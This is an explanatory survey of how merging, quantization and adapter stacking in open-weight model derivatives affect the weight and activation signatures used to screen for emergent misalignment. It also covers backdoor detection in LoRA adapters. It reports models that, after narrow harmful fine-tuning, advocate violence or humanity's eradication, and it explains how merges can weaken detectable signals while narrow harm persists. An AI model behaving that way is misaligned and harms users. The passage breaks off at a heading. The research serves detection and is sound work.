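# How merging, quantization and stacked adapters change the signs of misalignment in derived language models

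## Derived models and emergent misalignment

Many companies publish the weights of their language models, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can use them to make a new model, called a derivative, and share it, so derivatives are common. People make derivatives by training a model further, averaging its weights with those of other models, storing its weights in fewer bits, or adding small sets of new weights.

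Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, sometimes causes emergent misalignment, in which the model begins to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The training also leaves measurable traces, called signatures of misalignment, in the model's weights and in its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes text. A screen is a check for these signatures before someone uses or hosts a model. Researchers have mostly measured signatures in models that were only fine-tuned. A model on a public hub may also have been merged and compressed, and both operations change the values that a screen measures.

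### Deltas, adapters, merges, stacks and quantized copies

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W₀ of a base model into W₁. The difference, Δ = W₁ − W₀, is called the delta. All fine-tunes of the same base share W₀, so they differ only in their deltas.

A full delta takes as much room to store as the model itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing W₀ and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the delta, ΔW = BA. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. An adapter is a set of these pairs, one for each of many matrices in the model, with each product usually multiplied by a fixed scaling factor.

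An adapter needs the right base model to work. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random and checked each against a base model that the study had specified, and only 6 passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they would barely change a model. Many of the adapters that failed would work on their own base, so the low pass rate shows how easily a careless user can combine an adapter with the wrong base, but not how many adapters are misaligned.

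A merge is one set of weights computed from several models without further training. In the plainest case a user takes two fine-tunes of one base and averages them with a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ)W₁ + λW₂ = W₀ + (1 − λ)Δ₁ + λΔ₂

The two shares of W₀ add up to W₀, so averaging the models is the same as averaging their deltas. More complex merge rules, such as TIES and DARE, drop or rescale parts of the deltas before combining them.

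Fine-tunes of one base model can be averaged because they keep the base's ordering of internal units and their weights stay close to the base's. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their units in a different order, and their average is usually worthless. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound on the loss (the training error) of an equal average. Let W₁ and W₂ now stand for all the weights of the two models, and let L measure how sharply the loss can curve. The average's loss exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most (L/8)‖W₁ − W₂‖², a limit that shrinks as the parents get closer.

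A stack is several adapters applied to one base, each with its own weight: W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂, and so on. The weights need not sum to one, so a user can run every adapter at full strength, whereas in a two-way merge a larger share for one component means a smaller share for the other. The combination may exist only in the memory of the computer that runs it, with no uploaded file of it to screen.

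Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Publishers commonly use 16 bits per weight. A quantized copy might use four, so the software rounds each weight to one of only 16 values. This shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, so it fits on a laptop.

### One chain from base model to download

Suppose a company releases a base model of that size. A developer trains an adapter on medical questions, adds BA into W₀ and uploads the sum as an ordinary model, so the adapter no longer exists as a separate file. A second user likes this model's medical knowledge and another fine-tune's prose, and averages the two with mergekit, a popular merging toolkit. A third user converts the merge into a 4-bit GGUF file, a format for running models on home computers, and this is the file that somebody with a laptop downloads. If Q stands for the rounding,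 the file holds

Q(W₀ + (1 − λ)Δ₁ + λΔ₂)

If the medical data was bad, Δ₁ is the delta that matters. A screen that subtracts W₀ from this file gets a scaled-down Δ₁ mixed with part of an unrelated Δ₂ and rounding error.

Real family trees look much like this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced them through the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of such models. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Its direct children were 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Quantization tends to be the last step. Some families on Hugging Face span nearly 40 generations. People also use the later generations, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) attributes 7% of model downloads to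 models that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation.

Derived models are documented less well than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes a model on the hub, is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. Someone running a derived model on a laptop therefore has little chance of learning what medical data went into it, or that there was any.

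### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face listed 2,977,069 models in mid-June 2026. No source sorts all of them by type. The most detailed breakdown is *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on the hub that covers the derivatives of 20 publishers of base models. Four publishers of language models give an idea of the proportions (a small "other" category makes up the rest of each total):

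| Base-model publisher | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |
| Mistral AI | 13,554 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 |

Adapters make up 70% of the Qwen derivatives and about 53% of the derivatives of all 20 publishers' models, though the second figure includes many adapters for image generators.

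The table also has a column for merges, with a zero in every row. The zeros almost certainly reflect missing data, because Laufer and colleagues did find merges on the hub. They describe merges as considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative but give no count.

The counts in the quantized column are probably far too low as well. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, counted 176,000 public GGUF models in a post that appears to date from May 2026, with about 9,200 new ones a month in March and April. The table lists fewer than 26,000 quantized copies for all 20 publishers combined. One likely reason is that many GGUF files name a fine-tune or a merge as their parent, so a count by original publisher would miss them. The hub also has no single flag for quantization, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, had to search model names and tags for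 terms like "gguf" and "4bit".

The number of Qwen derivatives depends heavily on which models are counted. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from the hub's August report, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Even the lowest of these counts is far too many to inspect by hand.

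### What emergent misalignment is and how researchers score it

Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then answered prompts unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity.

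Domingues and colleagues call an increase in bad behaviour emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it and both the question and the bad content of the answer lie outside the training domain. The increase must also not come merely from a loss of ability, since a less capable model will also say false and dangerous things.

Researchers usually measure a model's misalignment rate by having it answer a set of open questions many times. A second language model, the judge, gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. Answers that score 50 or less for coherence are excluded, and the misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment. If 80 of 100 answers are coherent and 20 of those score below 30 for alignment, the rate is 25%.

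The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the choice of questions. The original study reported a rate of about 20% on eight questions that its researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The coherence filter can also distort the rate, especially for derived models. A clumsy merge or very coarse quantization can make a model ramble, and the filter removes rambling answers from the count. This lowers the rate without any improvement in the model's behavior if the removed answers are mostly misaligned, and raises it if they are mostly harmless.

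Narrow harm is harmful behaviour in the domain of the training data, such as bad medical advice from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment is hostile or dangerous behaviour in domains the training data did not cover, such as answers to questions about money or marriage. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measure the two separately on the same adapters. For each, they report retention, which is the rate after an operation divided by the rate before it. In an invented example, if a merge cut a model's rate of broad misalignment from 20% to 5% and its rate of bad medical answers from 60% to 45%, retention would be 25% for broad misalignment and 75% for narrow harm. A single figure for "misalignment" would hide this difference, and a user who asks about drug doses cares mainly about narrow harm.

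### How common the effect is

Whether fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned depends mostly on the training data, and perhaps on the size of the model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and on secure code for comparison, with two random seeds each. They used their own test, in which the models completed 240 unfinished sentences and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions on both seeds. Both have over 200 billion weights, far more than models people usually run on a laptop. Three other models became significantly more misaligned on one seed.

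This result offers limited reassurance because insecure code is a weak trigger for open models. When the same researchers trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models shifted. They note that this training data overlaps with their test, whose questions cover harm and safety, so some of the shift reflects the narrow harm the models were trained on rather than broader misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues removed test questions from the training domain to avoid that overlap. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and expressed each change as a fraction of the largest increase possible. The average change was 0.22 for a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, 0.24 for a Qwen model with 8 billion and 0.57 for a Ministral model with 14 billion. Control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers barely changed. On the original eight questions, the average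 rate across the eight models was zero after training on insecure code and 18% after training on incorrect financial advice.

Small models can become broadly misaligned when trained on certain bad data. Qwen3.8-27B was an exception and hardly changed on any dataset, possibly because the adapters did not reach parts of its unusual architecture. The Ministral model lost almost seven points on ability tests, so part of its high score may come from this loss of ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

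Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion.

These results all come from fine-tunes that researchers made on purpose. No known study measures how often emergent misalignment occurs among the merges that people upload to Hugging Face. The rates above cannot be used as an estimate because they describe models trained on harmful data, and nobody knows how many community models were trained on such data or derived from models that were.

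### How a signature can mislead

Merging a harmless model into a misaligned one shrinks the harmful weight delta and usually makes bad answers rarer too, so a weaker signature can accurately reflect weaker misalignment. However, a detection threshold chosen on unmerged fine-tunes can pass a merged model that still gives one user in fifty a seriously harmful answer.

Signs of misalignment can also disappear while harm remains. When Zhou and Rodolà merged misaligned adapters with harmless ones, broad misalignment generally faded faster than the narrow harm that came with it. A merged model may therefore pass a test made of general questions and still give bad medical advice. The experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the traces in weights and activations fade with the broad misalignment or last as long as the narrow harm. The value of screening for those traces depends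 on which of these happens.

Finally, a signature can appear where there is no misalignment. Quantizing an untouched base model and subtracting the original weights leaves a delta spread over nearly the whole model, even though nobody has fine-tuned it. A screen that treats a large or oddly shaped delta as suspicious could flag this harmless file. The remedy in this simple case is to subtract a matched reference instead, meaning the base model quantized in the same way as the file under test. The delta of the untouched model is then exactly zero.

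## The traces a screen measures

A screen can check a model's activations for signs of misalignment, which requires running the model on some text, or check its weights, which requires only reading the file. Both methods measure a difference, so a poor choice of what to compare can create a false sign of misalignment or hide a real one.

### Signatures in activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that researchers often use to study emergent misalignment, has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each vector. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two random vectors of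 5,120 numbers, the cosine is typically about 0.014 above or below 0.

A misalignment direction comes from comparing a model's activations on bad answers with its activations on good ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this for three fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They took 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, ran the model over both answers, and averaged its vectors over the tokens of each. If mᵢ is the average for the misaligned answer to question i, and aᵢ the average for the aligned one, the direction at a given layer is

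v = (1/50) Σᵢ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

and they then scaled v to a length of one.

Even a well-behaved model represents a cruel answer differently from a kind one, so finding such a direction in a model is not evidence that the model is misaligned. The relevant measure is how far a derivative has moved along the direction. The direction may also capture the wrong contrast. Haseeb and Tahir warn that v could partly encode the content or style of the answers, all of which came from their medical fine-tune.

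Another signature can be measured without misaligned text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a base model with its fine-tune on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The researchers subtracted the base model's activation vector from the fine-tune's at the middle layer, then averaged the differences across samples for each of the first five token positions. The average shift pointed to the training topic even on random text, where it should be close to zero if training had changed only how the model handles that topic. The researchers identified the topic by inserting the shift into the model's activations on a neutral prompt and looking at which tokens the model predicted next. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

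The researchers tested 33 narrow fine-tunes, six of which were emergently misaligned. They also asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained for. GPT-5 identified the broad purpose more than twice as well with the activation results as it did by only chatting with the models.

This trace shows what the training was about, but not whether it did harm. A model fine-tuned on sound investment advice would probably produce "stocks" as well. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also mostly removed the trace.

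A more specific measure is how much of the change from base to derivative lies along a misalignment direction, v. Haseeb and Tahir took each model's vector at the last token of a question, computed its cosine with v, and subtracted the base model's value from the fine-tune's. At layer 23, the average difference over ten questions was 0.076 for the medical model, 0.087 for the financial one and 0.073 for the sports one, and it was positive on every question. These differences were small even though the models were plainly misaligned, with rates between 27% and 35% on a separate set of 168 questions. The difference also depends on the layer, and at layer 27 it was only 0.033 for the medical model.

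### One direction for several kinds of bad data

Someone who screens a download rarely knows which kind of harmful data to look for, so a single direction that worked for every kind would be useful. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether one exists, using three public adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf measured how each adapter shifted the base model's activations, subtracted a component common to the shifts, and compared the directions of what remained. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, their similarity averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers.

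For comparison, Nadaf put random adapters of matching size through the same steps and got 0.11. This is a fairer baseline than the 0.014 expected for random vectors, because subtracting a common component from several shifts makes the remainders slightly alike even when the adapters are unrelated.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.11 is very large, but all three adapters modify the same base model, so the result doesn't show whether the direction is common to different base models. The baseline also used random adapters rather than harmless fine-tunes. Three adapters trained on good advice might also move a model in a common direction, and a screen has to distinguish misaligned models from harmless ones like these.

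Nadaf provides better evidence that a direction of this kind affects behaviour. Before loading any adapter, Nadaf ran the base model on the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%.

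A measurement along this subspace would still be an imperfect gauge of behaviour. When Nadaf blocked the subspace in a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Either the trained model can also misbehave through other mechanisms or the blocking works less well after training, and the experiment cannot show which.

### Signatures in weights

The simplest weight signature is the norm of the delta, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures only how much fine-tuning changed the weights.

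More detail comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes a delta as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to activations that point along its input vector v (a different v from the misalignment direction) and adds a multiple of its output vector u to the result, scaled by the singular value σ. A rank-32 adapter has at most 32 such pieces in each matrix.

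The entropy of the singular values measures how evenly the change is spread over the pieces, and it is low when one piece dominates. It is H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where the share pⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values. A rank-4 adapter with singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and its entropy is 0.94. Four equal values would give the maximum for this rank, ln 4, or about 1.39.

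Halving every weight in the delta would halve its singular values and norm but would not change the shares, the entropy computed from them, or the vectors u and v. This matters for merges, which scale each delta down, although the second delta in a merge can change all of these measures.

The top output vectors can show what the fine-tuning did. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used them to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They took the top 20 output vectors from each of two matrices in every layer and recorded each vector's cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary conversations. They then flagged any prompt that pushed one of these similarities outside its usual range. Across nine set-ups, the method detected 93% to 100% of trigger uses and falsely flagged under 1% of harmless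 inputs.

That method checks prompts while a model is in use, so it can't flag anything until someone types the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the vectors to audit popular chat models before use, and found traces of training on emoji and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The largest components of a delta reflect whatever the training changed most, so if a small amount of bad data was mixed into much more good data, the harmful change may not be among them.

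A screen can also compare a suspect delta with one from a model known to be misaligned. Treating each delta as one long list of numbers, the cosine is

cos(Δ, Δ_bad) = ⟨Δ, Δ_bad⟩ / (‖Δ‖ ‖Δ_bad‖)

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Both deltas must come from the same base. For adapters, the comparison has to use the products BA, because many different pairs of B and A give the same product.

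Nadaf's results offer some support for this approach. Nadaf built a set of eight shared directions in weight space from the weight changes of the three public adapters. In another fine-tune on narrow bad data, 17% of the weight change (measured by its squared size) fell within these directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Nadaf did not build a similar set from harmless fine-tunes, so some of the overlap may occur with any fine-tuning of this base model.

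### What backdoor detectors reveal about weight statistics

The most thorough tests of norms and singular values come from work on backdoored adapters. These tests show how the statistics behave, but they are not evidence about emergent misalignment, which needs no trigger. There is no reason to assume that it affects the statistics in the same way as a backdoor.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer: the norm, the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the delta are far larger than the rest. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and it sorted 100 new adapters without error.

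On its own, the norm was the weakest statistic, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Entropy reached 0.75 to 0.82, and kurtosis reached 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma. For this kind of backdoor, the shape of the weight change distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones better than its size did. The best statistic differed between families, and a new family would need its own labelled set of clean and poisoned adapters.

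Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, got a different result using norms. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the variation in norm across matrices perfectly separated 34 clean and poisoned adapters. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the AUC of this statistic fell to 0.65, and the training run's random seed affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a small Llama model, the AUC fell to 0.56, although the average norm separated the adapters perfectly in a test with only six.

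Even on a single base model, a threshold set at one rank did not carry over to others. Lelle's statistic was higher for every poisoned adapter than for any clean adapter of the same rank, but the threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle points out that an adapter's configuration file states its rank, so a screen can keep a separate threshold for each. That doesn't help when someone has merged the adapter into the base model and uploaded only the merged model.

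### Why weight and activation scans can disagree

An experiment by Soligo and colleagues (2025), which Nadaf restates, suggests that a screen would fail if it searched a delta for the misalignment direction instead of running the model. They studied a rank-one adapter, whose delta can only add multiples of one vector to the model's activations. The cosine between that vector and the misalignment direction was only 0.04.

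Both can matter because each layer after the adapter transforms what the adapter added, and the misaligned answers come from the result. This fits Nadaf's summary of the experiment, in which the differences that the two vectors produce grow more alike in later layers, with a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. A weight scan measures only what the adapter added, so measuring the result of these transformations takes an activation scan.

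The figure of 0.04 comes from only one experiment. Nadaf calculates that it is about 2.9 standard deviations above what random vectors would give, so the two directions are not strictly unrelated. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's own vector also lowered the misalignment rate from 17% to 13%.

In Nadaf's experiments, blocking the persona subspace in the activations during training prevented misalignment, but keeping the weight updates out of the same subspace left the misalignment rate almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. In the three public adapters, only 0.3% of the weight change lay in that subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce broad misalignment in any of them.

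A scan of a delta for the misalignment direction can find nothing even when the model is badly misaligned. A scan that flags large deltas can make the opposite error, because a long fine-tune on harmless data can leave a large delta without moving the model towards misaligned answers. When the two scans disagree, that alone doesn't show which is wrong.

### Harmless changes that raise a score

A signature is useful for screening only if harmless fine-tunes score low on it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Nadaf found that the persona subspace overlaps the model's assistant direction, which separates its normal helpful persona from other characters (mean cosine 0.565 across three layers). A fine-tune that makes a model talk like a pirate or a gloomy detective might therefore register on a misalignment scan just because the model no longer sounds like an assistant. Nobody appears to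 have measured the size of this effect.

Removing the assistant component from the subspace before using it might reduce false alarms, but this has not been tested. When Nadaf removed that component in the training experiment, blocking the rest of the subspace still brought the misalignment rate to zero, so the subspace's effect on misalignment does not depend on the overlap.

Measures based on the probability of bad answers have a worse problem, because a screen that relies on them may barely distinguish a misaligned model from one trained on harmless data. Nadaf trained one adapter on bad data from four domains and another on the same amount of harmless data with the same spread. The average log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers rose by 128 with the bad data and by 115 with the harmless data. But when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad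 data and 1.0% after the harmless data.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. The direction here was the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the base model's on the same 115 questions, so it captured a shift between models rather than a contrast between bad and good answers. It told the two models' activations apart 99.6% of the time in all four families. After the same training on secure code, the figure was 50.0%, no better than chance.

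This control provides limited reassurance. It consisted of a single adapter on one model, and Syed reports an effect size of exactly zero for it. Training on secure code should change activations at least slightly, so the control adapter may have barely changed the model. Syed also measured misbehaviour by counting how often the model included code in answers to non-coding questions, which is very different from giving hostile advice, so the direction may mostly encode a tendency to write code.

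Syed's work gives a clear reason to compute directions separately for each model family. Subtracting a model's own direction from its activations removed 21 to 51 unwanted answers out of 115, while random directions did almost nothing in three of the four models. Directions translated from another family also reduced unwanted answers in some cases, but so did random ones.

Signatures can also change while behaviour stays the same. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce a report that an adapter's weights change direction sharply just as misalignment appears. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also in the reverse order. Every five steps they saved the adapter and checked whether its path through weight space had bent. A spike appeared near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't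 match any change in the misalignment rate. In later phases the path wavered whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

Nadaf objects that this study has no repeated runs or random baseline, and that the path an adapter takes in training differs from the activations of the finished model. The objection is fair, and someone screening a download also has no earlier checkpoints to compare. The result is still evidence against treating unusual movement in weight space alone as a sign of misalignment.

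In the same study, 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to correct the model's misalignment and protect it against later bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection vanished once the researchers matched the lengths. Length could distort a misalignment direction in the same way if the good answers used to compute it are longer than the bad ones.

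### What each signature depends on

The table shows how a smaller delta and the adapter's rank affect each signature, and which reference each signature needs. The second column assumes the delta is multiplied by a number between zero and one and nothing else is added. Its entries follow from the definitions, not from measurements on merged models. The finding about rank and the misalignment direction comes from a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt, which Nadaf summarises.

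| Signature | Effect of a smaller delta | Effect of adapter rank | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment direction | No fixed rule; its length is always set to one | Not measured | Bad and good answers of similar style and length, run through a model of the same family |
| Shift on ordinary text | Shrinks, roughly in proportion if the delta is small | Not measured | Activations of the base model on the same text |
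| Shift along a misalignment direction | Usually shrinks | Cosine with the direction fell as rank rose, and changed sign with full fine-tuning | Activations of the base model, and a direction from the same family |
| Norm and largest singular value | Shrink in exact proportion | Norm thresholds fail at other ranks | Weights of the base model |
| Entropy of the singular values | None | Maximum rises with rank r, as ln r | Weights of the base model |
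| Top singular vectors | None | Rank limits how many exist | Weights of the base model; without them, Zhong and Raghunathan's detection ranged from perfect to near chance |
| Cosine with a known misaligned delta | None | Not measured | Weights of the base model, and a misaligned delta from that same base |

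## Averaging a misaligned model with others

Merging shrinks the harmful delta and adds another parent's delta to it. We can calculate the size of both changes with simple geometry, but we need an experiment to see how they affect the model's answers. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiment with emergently misaligned adapters, broad misalignment fell much faster than the size of the harmful delta, unless the other parent was also misaligned.

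### What is left of the harmful delta

Let d be the delta of the misaligned model and e the delta of its partner, the other model in the merge. If the partner's share is λ, the merged delta is

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)d + λe

Suppose that d and e both have a norm of 1 and are orthogonal, so their cosine is 0. The projection of the merged delta on d, which measures how far it still extends in the harmful direction, is

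⟨ΔW(λ), d⟩ = (1 − λ)⟨d, d⟩ + λ⟨e, d⟩ = 1 − λ

because ⟨d, d⟩ = 1 and ⟨e, d⟩ = 0. By Pythagoras's theorem the norm of the merged delta is √((1 − λ)² + λ²), and dividing the projection by this norm gives the cosine:

cos(ΔW(λ), d) = (1 − λ) / √((1 − λ)² + λ²)

At λ = 0.25, the projection is 0.75 and the norm is √(0.5625 + 0.0625), or about 0.79, so the cosine is 0.95. The cosine drops to 0.83 at λ = 0.4 and 0.71 in an equal merge. It barely falls at first because adding a short perpendicular vector to a long one barely changes its direction. A screen that compares the merge with a copy of d would therefore show a close match even if a quarter of the merge came from another model.

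Orthogonality is a reasonable assumption for fine-tunes on different tasks. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine of only 0.011 between the deltas of two full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, although both fine-tunes concerned safety. If the two deltas have a cosine of c, the projection becomes 1 − λ + λc, and the cosine in an equal merge becomes √((1 + c)/2). With c = 0.3, the cosine in an equal merge is 0.81 instead of 0.71, so some overlap makes d easier to recognise. Assuming equal norms is much less realistic, since people who merge models from a public hub seldom rescale them first.

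### How fast broad misalignment fades

Zhou and Rodolà started from four public adapters trained by other researchers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. Zhou and Rodolà averaged each adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task, using seven mixing weights λ from 0.1 to 0.6. Before merging, they rescaled the benign adapter so that its delta had the same norm as the misaligned adapter's delta in every matrix. This made the amount of dilution at a given λ comparable across benign adapters.

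A judge model then scored roughly 1,400 coherent answers in each setting. Eight questions were general, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do about boredom. Eight more set the same situations in the adapter's domain, so that the person who wants a quick buck is a financial advisor, or the bored person is waiting in a bank.

The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging the medical adapters, alongside projections and cosines calculated from the formulas above. Nobody measured the projections and cosines on these merges.

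| Partner's share λ | Projection on d (derived) | Cosine with d (derived) | Qwen, benign partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 62% | 91% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 51% | 84% | 30% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 37% | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 10% | 96% | 5% | 83% |
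| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0% | 96% | 0% | 91% |

When the partner is benign, broad misalignment falls much faster than either geometric measure. At λ = 0.25, the merged delta still points almost exactly along d, but the Qwen model has lost about half of its broad misalignment. In an equal merge, half of d remains and the broad misalignment is almost gone. If these derived cosines are roughly right, a screen that flags any cosine above 0.7 would flag many merges that answer general questions normally.

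The partner doesn't need to contain any good behaviour to reduce misalignment. In a control experiment, Zhou and Rodolà used an adapter filled with random numbers, again with matched norms. At λ = 0.25, it left 38% of the Qwen medical model's broad misalignment, less than the benign adapter left. The same random adapter had a weaker effect on the financial models, leaving 87% of broad misalignment in Qwen and 60% in Llama, compared with 36% in the Llama medical model. Retention rates measured for one adapter at different mixing weights are therefore a poor guide to another adapter's, even on the same base model.

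Individual figures are also uncertain. Zhou and Rodolà reran the plain average, with about 480 answers per setting, when they compared it with other merge rules. In the rerun, the Qwen medical model kept 36% of its broad misalignment at λ = 0.25 and 5% at λ = 0.4, compared with 51% and 10% in the earlier run. Misalignment fell steeply in both runs, but a gap of ten or fifteen points between two cells is weak evidence of a real difference.

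### When the partner is misaligned too

Merging the medical adapter with the financial one on the same base model gave a different result, with broad misalignment staying between 83% and 96% on both models at every mixing weight. Both parents in these merges contribute broad misalignment, whereas each kind of bad advice comes from only one of them.

These percentages use a different baseline from those for a benign partner. Zhou and Rodolà divided the merge's rate by the weighted average of its parents' rates, so if the parents had rates of 30% and 40%, an equal merge with a rate of 35% would score 100%. The different baseline cannot explain the gap between 95% and 1%. Even if the second parent had a rate of zero, the average would be half of the first parent's rate, and 95% of that would still be almost half of the original misalignment.

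This result is a problem for a screen that compares models with one known harmful delta. If the medical and financial deltas were orthogonal, an equal merge of the two would have a cosine of 0.71 with the medical delta, the same as a merge with a benign partner, even though the first merge keeps nearly all of the broad misalignment and the second loses nearly all of it. The two harmful deltas probably overlap somewhat, which would raise the cosine for their merge, but nobody has reported how much they overlap in these adapters.

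Some evidence suggests that different kinds of bad data act on the same parts of a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one narrow domain caused less emergent misalignment when researchers first deleted the weights that mattered for misalignment in another. Deleting random weights had no such effect. This fits Nadaf's finding that several kinds of bad data share an activation direction. If two harmful adapters push the model in a common direction, averaging them reinforces that push, which would explain why the behaviour survives.

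An activation scan might therefore work better here than a comparison of weights. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) discusses cross-task linearity, under which each layer's output in a merged model is close to the average of its parents' outputs at that layer. If this held for misaligned adapters, the shift along a misalignment direction would average too. Haseeb and Tahir's medical and financial fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model had shifts of 0.076 and 0.087, so an equal merge should shift by about 0.08. An equal merge of the medical fine-tune and a benign model with no shift should shift by about 0.04. That difference would distinguish the two cases, but a shift of 0.04 would have to count as nearly harmless on general questions. Researchers have not checked the prediction on any merge of misaligned models.

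### Narrow harm lasts longer

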